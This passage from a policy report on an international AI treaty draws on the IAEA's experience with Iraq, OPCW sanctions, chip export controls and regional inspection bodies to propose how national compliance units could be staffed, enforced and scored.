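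The declared accounts were accurate but showed almost nothing of the weapons programme. Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium elsewhere at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. One method used huge magnets to separate the atoms. The United States had used it in the 1940s and then abandoned it as inefficient, so hardly anyone was looking for it. Iraq built a plant for it at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and supplied the electricity through an underground cable. The site had no security fence of its own to attract satellite analysts' attention.

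Iraq's national accounts could not reveal its secret nuclear work, because the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission kept the accounts and was also involved in that work. The IAEA concentrated on declared material at agreed points. It had a legal right to ask for special inspections elsewhere but had never used that right to search for undeclared sites. Foreign companies had sold Iraq much of its equipment, but their governments had no routine duty to report the sales to the IAEA.

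Iraq also came close to exploiting the gap between inspections. After invading Kuwait, it started a crash programme to take highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel and make a single bomb before inspectors noticed. Allied bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work. Iraq admitted to the plan only in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

Inspectors uncovered the enrichment programme because Iraq had lost the war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, they photographed lorries carrying parts of the magnets away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes.

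The IAEA's members agreed on the Additional Protocol as a remedy in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare every building at a nuclear site, research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of key equipment. Inspectors can ask for access with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also take dust samples, which may contain traces of uranium long after the equipment has gone. More than 140 states have the protocol in force, but joining is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

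An AI treaty should make these powers compulsory from the start. A unit would declare all the buildings around a large data centre, including those without chips, and the global body would get sales records directly from the makers of chips, network switches and cooling equipment. These records matter even more for AI than for uranium, because a deleted training run leaves no dust for inspectors to sample. The global body also should not rely on satellite images of power lines, because cables can be buried, as one was at Tarmiya.

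### Measures against a state

A treaty needs several steps between a polite letter and a crisis:

| Step | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | One state or the global body | Five European states questioned Russia through the OPCW in March 2026 |
| Technical help | Global body and the state | The OPCW reviews draft laws |
| Finding of non-compliance | Governing board or council | The IAEA's board found Iraq in breach in July 1991 |
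| Loss of rights | Conference of all members | Syria lost its vote in the OPCW in April 2021 |
| Trade limits | Each member, under its own law | Countermeasures against Iran and North Korea |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | Board, council or conference | The IAEA reported Iraq's breach in 1991 |

The global body can skip steps such as consultation and technical help when time is short. These steps suit a state with a weak unit, but they would waste weeks if a state were training a banned model.

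A determined violator loses very little when the organisation suspends its rights. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete a list of measures before it could vote again, according to SNHR. The Assad government did not give up its undeclared munitions to get its vote back.

The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but it needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The OPCW's monthly reports on Syria also go to the Council, under a resolution cited in the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). These reports did not ensure that the Council would act. In November 2017, Russia vetoed an extension for the joint UN and OPCW team that had found the Syrian government used chemical weapons.

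In June 2018, the OPCW's members got around the Security Council veto by voting to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. No single state could block that vote, but the OPCW still can't impose sanctions like the Security Council's.

A veto is most harmful when the accused state holds it. In its *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government said that Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 Russian breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention since 2022, and asked the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. Even if the OPCW did so, Russia could veto any Security Council sanctions. The United States and China, whose breaches of an AI treaty would matter most, could do the same. The treaty should therefore let a large majority of its members authorise measures that don't need Security Council approval.

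### Cutting off chips

AI proposals also include cutting the supply of advanced chips, a sanction that most regimes lack. Trager and colleagues would apply it to uncertified countries. Al Ramiah and colleagues combine export controls with caps on chip production and a worldwide register of where the chips go. They do not assume that governments are ready to agree to this.

An export ban works slowly. If faults removed 0.45% of the chips a year, as in the supercomputing study, a country with 59,000 chips would still have about 57,700 after five years without imports. The chips would be old by then and the country would fall behind in developing the best models, but it could finish a banned training run in the first week of the ban. Export controls are therefore better for punishing long-term neglect than for stopping an urgent breach.

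Al Ramiah and colleagues also discuss chips that need a licence to keep operating. If the global body stopped renewing the licences, existing chips would stop too. But the hardware isn't ready, and hospitals and banks would lose their computers along with the violator. Few governments would let a foreign organisation have the power to shut down their chips, especially if hackers might gain control of it.

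There are other objections to chip sanctions:

- They barely affect a country that makes its own chips, and they give others a reason to start.
- Smugglers profit from them, and smuggled chips don't appear in any register.
- Exporting countries can use them against commercial rivals and call it treaty enforcement.
- They hurt poor countries most, since these have no domestic suppliers.

The risk of commercial misuse is the easiest to reduce. A treaty could allow chip sanctions only after a published finding of non-compliance, with a list of what the state must do to have the sanctions lifted. Trager and colleagues would also give countries without leading AI companies seats on the board of their proposed organisation, partly to stop members from using it for unrelated political ends. Production caps avoid some of the unfairness because they restrict everyone, but they work only if every chip-making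 country accepts them.

### States that can't staff a unit

A unit with the sample organisation's 100 staff would employ 1% of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 inhabitants. Tuvalu and Somalia are both among the 27 states without a reported chemical weapons law and the six that ICAO has never audited. These two records are a reasonable first guide to which states will need help with an AI treaty. The global body should use both, because a state can have a gap in only one. Kiribati, for example, has a complete chemical weapons law but has never had an aviation audit.

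A country with no large data centres needs a few officials who can read customs records and a way to call for help, rather than 25 chip inspectors. But a foreign developer might build a data centre there because nobody will inspect it. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring the exporting state to confirm, before a shipment of more than 1,000 chips leaves, that a working unit will supervise them. Human rights reviews are harder to do without, because even a very small state may buy software to screen benefit claims or visa applications.

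Neighbouring countries can share a unit, and three existing bodies offer different models:

| Regional body | How it works | What an AI unit could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom, the European nuclear community | European Commission inspectors check companies' nuclear accounts directly, and the Commission can put a company that breaks the rules under outside management for up to four months | Strong common powers |
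| Argentine-Brazilian nuclear accounting agency (ABACC) | Since 1991, Argentine inspectors have checked Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors have checked Argentine ones | Inspectors with a reason to be suspicious |
| East African Community's aviation safety agency (CASSOA) | Member states share aviation experts | Scarce specialists |

The Euratom model gives inspectors the most power, but it depends on courts and a common legal system that took decades to build. ABACC is easier to copy, and it offers better protection against a state that cheats. Argentina and Brazil had been rivals with secret nuclear programmes, so each had good reason to inspect the other carefully. In both cases the IAEA still reaches its own conclusions. A shared AI unit should not replace the global body's inspectors either, because neighbours may agree to overlook each other's breaches.

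Sharing experts is the most realistic choice for small states. Ten countries that can each pay for ten people could together fund a unit the size of the sample organisation. Eighty people would work in a common office with a laboratory. At home, each country would keep a lawyer to apply for warrants and an official to deal with local companies.

Each country would remain responsible for its own compliance. ICAO insists on this when states delegate aviation oversight, and warns that they still need enough staff to work with the regional body and understand its reports. Someone also has to check the regional body. ICAO now assesses and scores regional bodies, starting with CASSOA in October 2024, but the assessment is voluntary and the bodies have to pay for it. An AI treaty should make this assessment compulsory, because a weak regional unit would fail ten countries at once.

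### A scorecard

The global body could judge each unit on eight measures, two about its legal basis and six about what happens in practice. The pass marks are proposals, since nobody has tested them on an AI unit.

| Measure | Pass mark | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | | |
| Complete and current law | All duties covered, and new thresholds in force within 60 days | Only 82 of 193 states had confirmed a 2020 change to the chemical list by 2025 |
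| Separation | The unit has no part in any AI programme | The body that kept Iraq's nuclear accounts was also involved in the secret programme |
| **Practice** | | |
| Staff | At least 80% of technical posts filled | Qualified staff is one of the weakest parts of aviation oversight |
| Reporting | Declarations on time, and letters answered | Only 9 of the 27 states without a chemical weapons law answered the OPCW in 2025 |
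| Correction | At least 80% of problems fixed within a year | States score 57% on resolving aviation safety problems |
| Equal treatment | Cases against domestic companies take no more than 1.5 times as long as others | Japan's nuclear industry captured its regulators before Fukushima |
| Outside match | Every difference from manufacturers' records explained within 30 days | Iraq's declared accounts balanced |
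| Access | Inspectors can enter undeclared buildings within 24 hours | Iraq enriched uranium in places outside routine inspection |

The global body should publish all eight results and not average them, because the remedy depends on which marks are low. A state that fails on law probably needs drafting help and a deadline. Low marks for staff, reporting and correction suggest a lack of capacity. If only separation and equal treatment are poor, the likely problem is capture. A failure on outside match or access calls for an inspection within days, however good the other marks are.

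The unit in the chip example would do well on reporting because it disclosed the loss within a day. It would fail on outside match until it could explain what happened to the 220 chips still missing. That failure would not prove that the government was hiding the chips, but it would give the global body good reason to count the country's other chips itself.
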